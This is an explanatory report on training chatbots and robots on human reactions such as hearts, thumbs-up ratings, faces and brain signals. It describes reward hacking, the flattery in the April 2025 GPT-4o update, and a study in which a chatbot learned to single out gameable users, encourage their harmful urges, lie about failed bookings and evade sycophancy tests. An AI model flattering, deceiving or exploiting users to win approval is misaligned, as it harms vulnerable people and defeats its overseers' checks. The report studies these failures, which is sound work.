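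The team found this loss even though answers that score well on hearts also tend to score well on helpfulness. They explain that training can improve only so much at once, so effort put into hearts leaves less for everything else. Safety conflicted more directly with hearts because of the refusals.

The chatbot started saying goodbye at odd moments. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with a weight of 0.3 kept saying "bye". Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

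This happened because users who got what they came for tended to say thank you and then leave a heart on the chatbot's goodbye. Answers containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average answer to have a heart. The reward model correctly learned that goodbyes went with hearts in the data, but a satisfying conversation had led to both. The chatbot could get the higher score by saying goodbye without having satisfied the user first.

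The goodbyes explain only a little of the increase in hearts. If a "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, raising the share of such answers from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would add about 2 percent to the total, but hearts rose by 28 percent. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and tone is the obvious candidate. The answers didn't get longer, but they became bubblier and had more exclamation marks. The original chatbot wished a grateful user a wonderful rest of the day, while a high-scoring answer used the phrase "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

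Chai's 2023 experiment had the opposite bias, since its simplest rule counted any reply that ended the conversation as a failure. Rewarding further messages trains a chatbot to discourage people from leaving, whereas rewarding hearts trains it to end conversations. Both biases come from the circumstances in which people react and have little to do with what they want from the conversation.

Very few reactions drive the whole change. The version with the highest weight received 280 extra hearts per million answers, and the tone of its answers changed for everybody. More than 99.8 percent of answers got no heart in either version. The live test can't show whether the people who read those answers liked the new tone, disliked it or didn't notice.

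### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reported on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

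OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' choices well before that. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. The company called this training LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Prerelease versions with a lot of this training did not do noticeably better on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the one they like. Some employees warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because the model was popular.

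The April update added another reward, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that together they caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which until then had kept the flattery down.

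A reward can lose influence when another reward is given more weight. In the earlier example of the business plan, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up was 0.55 for a frank answer and 0.62 for a flattering one. Suppose the primary reward is 0.8 for the frank answer and 0.7 for the flattering one. If the thumbs-up has a weight of 1, the frank answer scores higher, with 1.35 against 1.32. If the weight rises to 2, the flattering answer scores higher, with 1.94 against 1.90, even though the primary rewards haven't changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't give its weights, but changing the weights in any sum of rewards can change which answer scores higher. Training then pushes the chatbot toward that answer, even if the gap is small.

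OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests on a small share of users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The last check was a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in extravagant language. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both versions could be true if that discussion never reached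 the formal review. By both accounts, OpenAI gave the good numbers from users more weight than the misgivings of some experts.

The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April, and complaints began right away. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model.

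The A/B test was unlikely to catch this because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, some of which the training had rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good. The checks OpenAI required before release did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

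The reason the update pleased the test users but annoyed so many others is less obvious. The loudest complaints may have come from atypical ChatGPT users. Compliments may also be pleasant at first but grating when repeated. OpenAI favors something like the second explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also won on daily return visits, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, so relying on that measure would have led to the same mistake.

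The rollback didn't end the problem either, because the version OpenAI restored, a late-March model known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than an older version.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI publicly attributed it to a combination of changes, while the Times reported that the company's teams had found a single cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Sycophancy also has other sources. Earlier studies found it in models trained on the judgments of paid annotators, and it is unclear how much of it was present before any such training, from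 the text the models had been trained on.

### Did OpenAI return to user signals?

In December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining ground, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told employees in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes these signals as including one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professionals' evaluations of the answers. The memo gave topping LM Arena's rankings as an example of what the company should achieve.

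Training chatbots on users' reactions has a clear commercial appeal. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that training on user signals had given daily use a "wow" bump. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it described the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and scores of users complained that it was cold. The company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set the goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

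OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced that feedback against expert review and extensive testing, according to the Journal article that Low reposted. These measures may have made the signals safe to use, since a reward with a small weight does less damage than one with a large weight, as Meta's helpfulness scores show. But the memo is evidence only of what Altman wanted. It doesn't establish what weight the signals had in any later model, or whether they made that model more flattering.

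OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. That figure is a poor guide to how many people wanted to keep it, because only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reports, citing people briefed on the decision, that OpenAI retired the model partly because it had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

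### Harm to a small minority

Researchers had warned before the GPT-4o episode that training on user feedback could harm a few people while average scores looked fine. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it toward answers with strong approval and away from answers with strong disapproval.

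They set up four kinds of conversation in which honesty would sometimes cost approval:

- In therapy conversations, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of being encouraged.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see that it had.
- Users who wanted advice were undecided about something harmful, and went on to rate the chatbot more highly if they did it and enjoyed it.
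- Users who asked political questions liked to hear agreement.

The chatbot began with ordinary safety training and at first behaved well in most of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training on user reactions, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views.

Not everyone rewards a therapist for bad advice, so in a further experiment the researchers made only a small share of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful behavior could win their approval. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sound advice. The result held when the descriptions did not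 openly call these users gullible.

An example with invented numbers shows why it is enough for 2 percent of users to be gameable. Sound advice has a 0.8 chance of approval from ordinary users and a 0.3 chance from gameable ones, while harmful encouragement has chances of 0.1 and 0.9. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice has an average approval of 0.79, and one that encourages everyone averages about 0.12. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers averages 0.802. This is only 1.5 percent better than giving everyone sound advice, a gain that a company would barely notice on its dashboard. But treating gameable users differently does not lower approval among the other 98 percent, so nothing in the reward discourages it.

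The obvious safeguards did not work well. Adding standard safety examples made little difference in the therapy conversations, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to another kind of deception. It began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful models, and when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

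Williams and colleagues also had the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the training had never rewarded the reasoning. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but they are cautious about calling it evidence of intent, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its answer.

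The study's weak point is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. They concede that the feedback in the advice conversations was unrealistic, and they had no real users, partly because exposing people to such models could be unethical. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behavior, so it wasn't limited to one small chatbot. The experiments show that a chatbot trained this way will learn to find and exploit users who reward harmful behavior, if such users exist and it can recognize them, but not how many real people respond this way.

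The GPT-4o episode supports part of the warning. Approval and return visits looked good on average while the model was giving some people dangerous encouragement. But nobody has shown that HH singled out vulnerable people. It flattered everyone, including people trying to make fun of it. A chatbot that remembers its users has more information it could use to target them, though. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general. Altman's December memo called for more personalization as well as more use of user signals.

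Evidence of harm consists mostly of individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. By early 2026 a California judge had ordered the consolidation of 13 lawsuits involving suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and at least one killing. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Such cases can show that a conversation went badly wrong, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have fallen ill anyway. A group that looks for victims of chatbots will also find more of them among users of the most popular one.

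After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. Another 0.15 percent or so showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Many people in any large population have psychotic or manic episodes, and some of them use ChatGPT, so these figures don't show how many people it has harmed. To learn whether a sycophantic model makes such episodes more likely, OpenAI would have to compare users who had that model with similar users who didn't. It may already have some of the data, because its A/B tests randomly assigned people to different versions, but tests on a small share of users might be too small to detect something this rare.

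### Do people want to be flattered?

People often prefer a flattering answer, and the preference isn't limited to vulnerable people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

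Unlike thumbs and hearts, the experiments measured an effect on users separately from their approval, and the two moved in opposite directions. A company that used the ratings as a reward would have made its model worse for people's relationships. However, the experiments measured harm by what participants said they intended to do, and a person who feels vindicated in the laboratory may still apologize at home. Willingness to use a model again is also only an intention. OpenAI's test of HH is better evidence of whether people come back, since it recorded actual return visits, but the company hasn't released the figures, and HH differed from the other versions in more than its flattery.

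The devotion of GPT-4o's users is harder to judge. To Vima quotes a man who credits the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt and prompting him to repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about its retirement. Some of these users may have been attached to the model because it agreed with everything they said, and others because it was warm. Warmth is different from sycophancy, since a doctor can be kind while telling a patient to stop smoking. A heart or a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish the two, so training on these reactions tends to increase both.

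Later models appear to flatter less than GPT-4o, though the evidence is uneven. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems and tailoring its advice to them, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The comparison tested safety in a crisis more than everyday flattery. Researchers told the Journal in early 2026 that flattery still affected all chatbots to some extent. Some users think ChatGPT is as bad as ever, but in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five ways to provoke flattery and came away with a different impression. Five informal tries by one person can't settle the matter, especially if a model behaves differently with different people, as in the experiments with simulated users.

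## How have agents been trained on faces and brain signals?

Researchers have trained agents on faces and brain signals only in small experiments, most of them short and many in simulation. The agents usually learned something useful, but no study gave an agent both enough time and freedom of action to show whether it would drift the way feeds and chatbots have.

The experiments use reactions for two purposes. In some, reactions help an agent learn a task, such as picking up passengers, that has its own measure of success. If the reactions mislead the agent, researchers can see its score on the task fall. In others, the reaction is the goal. When researchers train a drawing program to make people smile, a smile counts as success whatever caused it, much as a like does in a social media feed.

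### Learning a task from faces

Several early systems treated a smile as approval. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to interpret facial expressions, using a task where they already knew which events were good and bad.

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on these earnings, so they had a reason to want the taxi to do well. It often did badly because it switched at random among three plans, two of which were to hit roadblocks or parked cars. The researchers told viewers that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but not that the reactions would teach a machine.

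The network learned to predict from the video which of the three events had just happened. Its only inputs were movements of the face and head, not the taxi's position or actions, so the researchers could reuse it for other tasks.

They then used the network to teach a taxi that didn't know which kind of object was worth +6, −1 or −5. There are six ways to assign the three values to the three objects. The taxi began by treating all six as equally likely and updated them after each event:

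new probability of an assignment ∝ old probability × probability the network gives that value, judging by the face

Suppose the taxi drives onto an object, and the network estimates from the viewer's expression a 0.5 chance that the object was worth −5, a 0.3 chance that it was worth −1 and a 0.2 chance that it was worth +6. The probability that this kind of object is the worst one rises from one third to 0.5. A second identical reaction raises it to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.66. The taxi then drives as if the most probable assignment were true.

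The taxi uses faces as evidence of what the objects are worth, then tries to collect the valuable ones. This removes the incentive to make the viewer smile, which rewarding smiles directly would create.

The evidence in the faces was weak, though. Six of the researchers tried to rank the three objects by watching the viewers' faces, without knowing which object was which. On average they put about 60 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only one of the six did significantly better than chance. The network also beat guessing on new recordings of the same viewers.

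Because the pandemic had begun, the researchers ran the live test informally, with ten unpaid friends in their own homes. The taxi finished with a positive score in nine of the ten sessions. The assignment it rated most probable at the end led to optimal driving in seven sessions, but the taxi gave a fairly high probability to passengers being worth the most in only three. The researchers also adapted the network to score a real robot arm sorting cans into a recycling bin. When they averaged its scores over 14 of the original viewers, its ranking of eight arm movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

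Smiles made up a large share of the viewers' reactions but were not strongly related to whether events were good or bad. Frowns and nods were better indicators. A system that counted every smile as approval would have learned little from smiles.

People also behave differently when they believe their faces are teaching a machine. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train an agent to play a version of Super Mario by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, although only the key presses did. These visitors exaggerated their expressions, which made it easier for a model to predict their key presses from their faces. In a later simulation, an agent could learn from such predictions alone. But a smile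 put on for a machine is closer to a deliberate rating than to a spontaneous reaction, so accuracy measured on people who think they are teaching may overstate how well a model can interpret the faces of people who don't.

### Error signals and a robot arm

The error-related potential looks better suited to teaching than a smile, because it appears when a person notices a mistake. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used it to help a simulated robot arm with seven joints learn to carry an object past obstacles. The arm's basic reward was sparse, which means that it got points only for succeeding and lost them only for collisions. An untrained arm rarely succeeds, so a sparse reward gives it little to learn from. The researchers therefore added a small reward at every step:

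total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

Here p is an EEG decoder's estimate of the probability that a person would see the arm's latest move as a mistake, and α is the weight on this human feedback. A move with p = 0.2 adds 0.3α to the reward, a move with p = 0.9 subtracts 0.4α, and a move the decoder can't classify adds nothing.

| Weight on brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
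|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Giving the brain signal a moderate weight helped, but the largest weight made the arm worse at its task than having no brain signal. The arm also had the fewest collisions at the largest weight. Kim and colleagues think this weight amplified errors in the decoded signal and made the arm too cautious. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points for success and 9 or more for collisions, so the differences in collisions may be chance.

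A larger weight α could produce an arm that avoids its task. Suppose, as an invented example, that finishing is worth 80 points and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. One arm never finishes, but its moves look fine, so its average p is 0.2 and it collects 300α points. Another arm finishes, but some of its moves look wrong, so its average p is 0.4 and it collects 80 + 100α points. The arm that finishes scores higher at α = 0.3, with 110 points against 90, but the arm that never finishes scores higher at α = 0.5, with 150 against 130. Meta's researchers had a milder version of this problem when they raised the weight on hearts and the chatbot became less helpful.

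*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis by the same lead researcher, reports larger gains on a similar task. In the last third of training, an arm with only the sparse reward never succeeded. An arm with the brain signal succeeded 39 percent of the time, and one with a dense reward, hand-designed to keep the arm near an ideal path, succeeded 54 percent of the time. The decoder's accuracy was usually between 70 and 90 percent, and the arm often learned well even from the people whose signals were hardest to decode.

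In the thesis, however, the best weight was the highest one tested, 0.7. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the thesis calculated the brain reward as 1 − p and used a different version of the task. But they suggest that engineers can't know the right weight in advance. They have to try several and see which gives the best score on the task, which they can't do when the reaction is the only goal.

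A more basic problem is that nobody watched either arm. Both studies replayed EEG from the same public dataset, recorded in an earlier experiment while 12 people watched a real robot. Both describe feeding these recordings to the decoder in sequence, but neither explains how a recording was matched to what the simulated arm had just done. Without matching, the signal would have been unrelated to the arm's behavior. The thesis's motivation is that a robot could learn how much space people like it to leave around objects, but recordings from an earlier experiment can't show what anyone thought of how close this arm came to the cereal box. The results therefore suggest that a noisy error signal can speed up learning, but not that the arm learned anyone's preferences.

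### Blood flow as a performance score

A group at Tufts University has been working with fNIRS, in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. The signal lags events by five to seven seconds, but movement disrupts it less than it disrupts EEG.

The group recorded 25 people as they watched or steered agents in up to three settings: a simulated robot arm, a moon lander and the game Flappy Bird. The agents that people watched started out competent and later began to fail. An early report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), found that a decoder scored about 77 percent at telling good performance from bad, and 72 percent at telling apart good, mediocre and terrible performance.

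*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), the fuller account, reports lower scores. These are F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and missed cases.

| Decoder tested on | Good or bad | Good, mediocre or terrible |
|---|---|---|
| People it had trained on | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |
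| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The figures for new people are averages over the six combinations of setting and role. Without calibration, the decoder did no better than guessing. After calibration on a fifth of the new person's data, it was only slightly better than chance at telling good performance from bad. Participants described watching the moon lander and Flappy Bird agents as "boring", which may have weakened the signal. Boredom would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory, where people would have less reason to keep watching.

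In 2026 the group used such recordings to train an agent. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, took data from 21 people and fed the decoded signal into the training of a simulated arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. They compared three places to put the signal:

- Adding it to the reward gave little or no improvement over the ordinary reward.
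- Using it to decide which past experiences the arm should learn from more often gave a modest improvement.
- Adding it to the arm's Q-values, its estimates of how much total reward each action will eventually bring, gave the largest improvement.

The signal helped most at the beginning of training. It helped a little if the researchers introduced it once the arm was succeeding 20 percent of the time, and not at all if they introduced it later. When they deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the gains shrank, which is reasonable evidence that the decoded signal had produced them.

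It is less clear that the signal carried the viewers' opinions. The researchers labeled the moves by how well the agent performed compared with nearly optimal policies, not by asking viewers which moves were good. They then trained the decoder to predict those labels. If someone preferred a slower, gentler arm, that preference would have counted as an error in training. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match what participants thought. The method also requires an agent that can already do the task well, which reduces the need for brain signals.

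### Making people smile

Cui's group warned that companies could read people's faces without their consent to make advertisements or political messages more persuasive. The reaction itself would then be the goal, and there would be no separate measure, like the taxi score, to check it against.

Natasha Jaques worked on a harmless way of training AI with human reactions a year before she trained chatbots on sentiment and typed laughter. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a program that had learned to draw simple pictures, such as cats and crabs, from a large collection of human doodles. Seven people first rated 30 sketches in front of a webcam. Smiles went with higher ratings, and frowns and sad expressions with lower ones. The correlations were between about 0.4 and 0.6 in size, which made expressions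 a useful but rough guide to the ratings.

They then recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 sketches. Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers, so the team trained one network to predict from those numbers how a viewer's face would respond. They trained another to adjust the numbers until the predicted response improved. The prediction network, which serves as a reward model, had only 63 to 69 sketches to learn from for each kind of object.

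The new program's sketches did better in two tests. Among 76 new viewers, they drew slightly more amusement and less sadness than the original program's. Another 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the new program's 62 percent of the time (2,843 to 1,770). The second test matters more because it used people's stated opinions instead of counting smiles again. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering model lacked this kind of check.

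The program had learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. Its rhinoceroses also looked more like rhinoceroses, while the original program had often produced little more than scribbles. Better drawing explains at least some of the preference. The smiling cats are harder to interpret, because people may like them more or may just smile back at a smiling face. These two explanations are hard to separate because preferences were recorded only for the sketches as a whole.

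Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that facial expressions can be misleading. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces on the webcam feed, and one viewer beamed at a scribble. People also showed more sadness and less concentration as they saw more sketches. If a program learned continuously from one viewer, that viewer's fatigue could count against its latest drawings.

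Even so, the paper argues that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. The GPT-4o update is a counterexample because it won users' approval without serving their interests.

### Tutors and comedians

Robot tutors can use a child's expression as a reward in itself or as a means of improving the lesson. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes one system that learned from a weighted sum of engagement and valence (how positive or negative an expression is). Commercial software estimated both from the child's face. The reward for another robot, a language-learning companion called Tega, combined engagement with how much the child had learned.

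Suppose a story teaches five new words and gets an engagement score of 0.6, while a silly dance teaches none and scores 0.9. A robot rewarded only for engagement will choose the dance. If each new word adds 0.1 to the reward, the story's total rises to 1.1 and the robot will choose the story instead. Engineers still have to choose the weight on learning well.

The longest of these trials took place in preschool classrooms. According to Li and colleagues, Gordon and colleagues' robot tutor worked with 34 children over two months and learned to adapt how it motivated each child, using a reward based on valence and engagement. They also describe a chess robot, tested with 40 children, that learned which kinds of empathic response suited each child, using the change in the child's mood after a response as its reward.

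Comedy is a purer case, because making the audience laugh is more or less the goal. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes how Heather Knight put a small humanoid robot on stage in 2011 to tell human-written jokes. Cameras tracked the audience's response to each line, and the robot used it to choose the next joke. The review suggests that audiences at such shows may have been responding partly to the novelty of a robot comedian, just as Jaques's viewers smiled at the idea of an AI that draws.

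Weber, Ritschel and colleagues built a robot that learned a listener's sense of humor from audible laughs and visible smiles alone (*Real-Time Adaptation of a Robotic Joke Teller Based on Human Social Signals*, 2018). It could choose among types of joke and add grimaces and sounds. Their paper *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (2018) reports a test with 24 people. A robot like this might learn that a grimace gets a laugh whatever the joke, which would be fine for a comedian but a problem for a tutor. A program that writes its own lines has cruder options. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) found that adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the predicted laughter of a simulated audience.

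### Revising an image until the signal is positive

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used EEG to judge the work of image generators. Ten volunteers each looked at 130 images, together with the prompts that had produced them, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. They answered twice, and the researchers discarded any image for which the answer changed. A decoder then predicted the answers from two seconds of EEG ending just before the button press. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

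The researchers put the decoder into a loop:

1. An image generator makes a picture, and the person looks at it.
2. If the decoder gives at least a 0.5 probability that the person is satisfied, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, another AI model criticizes the picture, rewrites the prompt and has the generator try again, up to five times.

Satisfaction was higher with the final image than with the first for all seven generators tested. It rose from 39 to 80 percent for Qwen-image-plus, from 65 to 92 percent for GPT-4o, and from 3 to 28 percent for Stable Diffusion XL. These figures are an independent check on the loop because they come from what five people said about the images, not from their EEG.

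The brain signal determined only whether to try again, and the model that rewrote the prompt had to infer what was wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the loop with one that rewrote every prompt five times regardless of the EEG, so their results don't show how much the signal contributed.

By a rough calculation, the signal could be useful even if rewriting achieved nothing. Suppose each new image has a 40 percent chance of satisfying the person and the decoder is right 80 percent of the time. In each round, the loop correctly accepts 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent of images and wrongly accepts 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent, so about 73 percent of accepted images are satisfying. Counting the few cases where the loop never accepts an image, about 71 percent of people end up satisfied. That rise from 40 to 71 percent is much of the improvement seen with Qwen-image-plus. With a starting chance of 3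 percent, the same calculation gives only about 10 percent. Stable Diffusion XL reached 28 percent, so rewriting probably accounted for most of its improvement.

The interface is meant to help people who can't speak or move easily, such as those with the motor neuron disease ALS. The researchers recorded healthy volunteers, with an average age of 21.5, as they deliberately judged each image. The decoder may therefore be detecting a considered judgment, which is what a patient would want it to detect. This leaves open whether it would work on someone who was just looking at pictures.

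### Could any of these systems have drifted?

None of these studies could have shown the kind of drift seen in feeds and chatbots. That drift occurs only when a system keeps learning from reactions to its own changed behavior and can get better reactions without doing better work.

| System | What it could vary | How it used reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated taxi | Its route on a grid | Live, for one short session per viewer |
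| Robot arms with EEG or fNIRS | Arm movements | Recordings only |
| Sketching program | Details of simple drawings | One round of training |
| Preschool tutor | Ways of motivating a child | Live, over two months |
| Joke-telling robot | Type of joke, grimaces, sounds | Live, while telling jokes |
| EEG image interface | The wording of a prompt | Live, up to five tries, with no training |

The robot arms could move in many ways, but the people in the recordings could not react to anything the arms learned to do. The sketching program learned from one batch of faces and then stopped learning. It was also limited to drawings that Sketch RNN could make, which restrained it much as a KL penalty restrains a chatbot. The image interface did not change how it made one picture based on what it had done for the last.

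The preschool tutor came closest, because it kept learning from the same children for two months. But it chose from motivational strategies its designers had given it. It could use the most entertaining ones more often, but it couldn't stop teaching or invent a new way to make a child smile.

Small sample sizes are another obstacle. Even Meta's far larger test of chatbots trained on heart reactions couldn't precisely measure a small change in how users reacted. An experiment with 10 or 25 people would probably miss such a change and would almost certainly miss harm confined to a small minority.

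## What happens when images and videos are optimized to excite the brain?

The robots and sketching programs that have learned from faces and brain signals had few ways to provoke a reaction. Neuroscientists have used other programs that can produce almost any picture or video, with the sole aim of making a neuron fire or a brain area respond more strongly. These programs usually succeed, though in people their pictures have rarely produced a stronger response than the best ordinary photographs.

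A strong brain response doesn't necessarily mean people like what they see or want more of it. Activity measured deep in the brain has forecast what other people choose to fund or watch. But a leading model's predictions of activity on the brain's surface did not show which moments of YouTube videos people replay.

### Letting a neuron pick the pictures

Neuroscientists who want to know what a visual neuron responds to have traditionally shown an animal pictures chosen by hand, which limits them to features they have already thought of. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe a way to automate the search:

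1. An image generator turns lists of numbers, or codes, into pictures. The first codes are random, so the first pictures look like noise.
2. The animal looks at the pictures while an electrode records how often the neuron fires.
3. The firing rate after each picture becomes that picture's score.
4. An optimizer uses the scores to propose a new batch of codes, for example by recombining the best ones and changing them slightly. The cycle then repeats.

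The optimizer requires no information about how the neuron works. A feed goes through the same cycle, using clicks instead of firing rates.

Xiao and Kreiman tested the method, XDream, on artificial neurons, the units of image-recognition networks, because a monkey can't be shown a million photographs. One unit detected goldfish. Its highest activation was 30.67 for 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 for a set of more than 1.4 million, where the best photograph showed a goldfish. After 500 rounds of 20 pictures each, XDream had made a picture that scored 72.42, almost 80 percent more than the best photograph. Xiao and Kreiman call such pictures super stimuli, and found them in nearly every network layer they tested. Searches that began from different random codes produced visibly different pictures that excited the unit about equally.

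XDream has also produced images that strongly excite real neurons in macaques. The most detailed recent evidence is in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026). Wang and Ponce recorded from electrodes implanted in three areas of the visual system: V1, the first stage in the cortex; V4, a middle stage; and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), a later one. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and its score was the average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared.

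Two searches ran side by side for each recording site, one with a generator that makes abstract textures and the other with a generator that makes realistic pictures of objects. A search counted as successful if firing rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds.

| Visual area | Successful searches, textures | Successful searches, objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
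| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The object generator's first pictures already looked like photographs, and they drew more firing than the first textures in all three areas. Within a few rounds, the textures drew more firing in V1 and V4. In PIT, both kinds of picture ended up exciting the neurons about equally.

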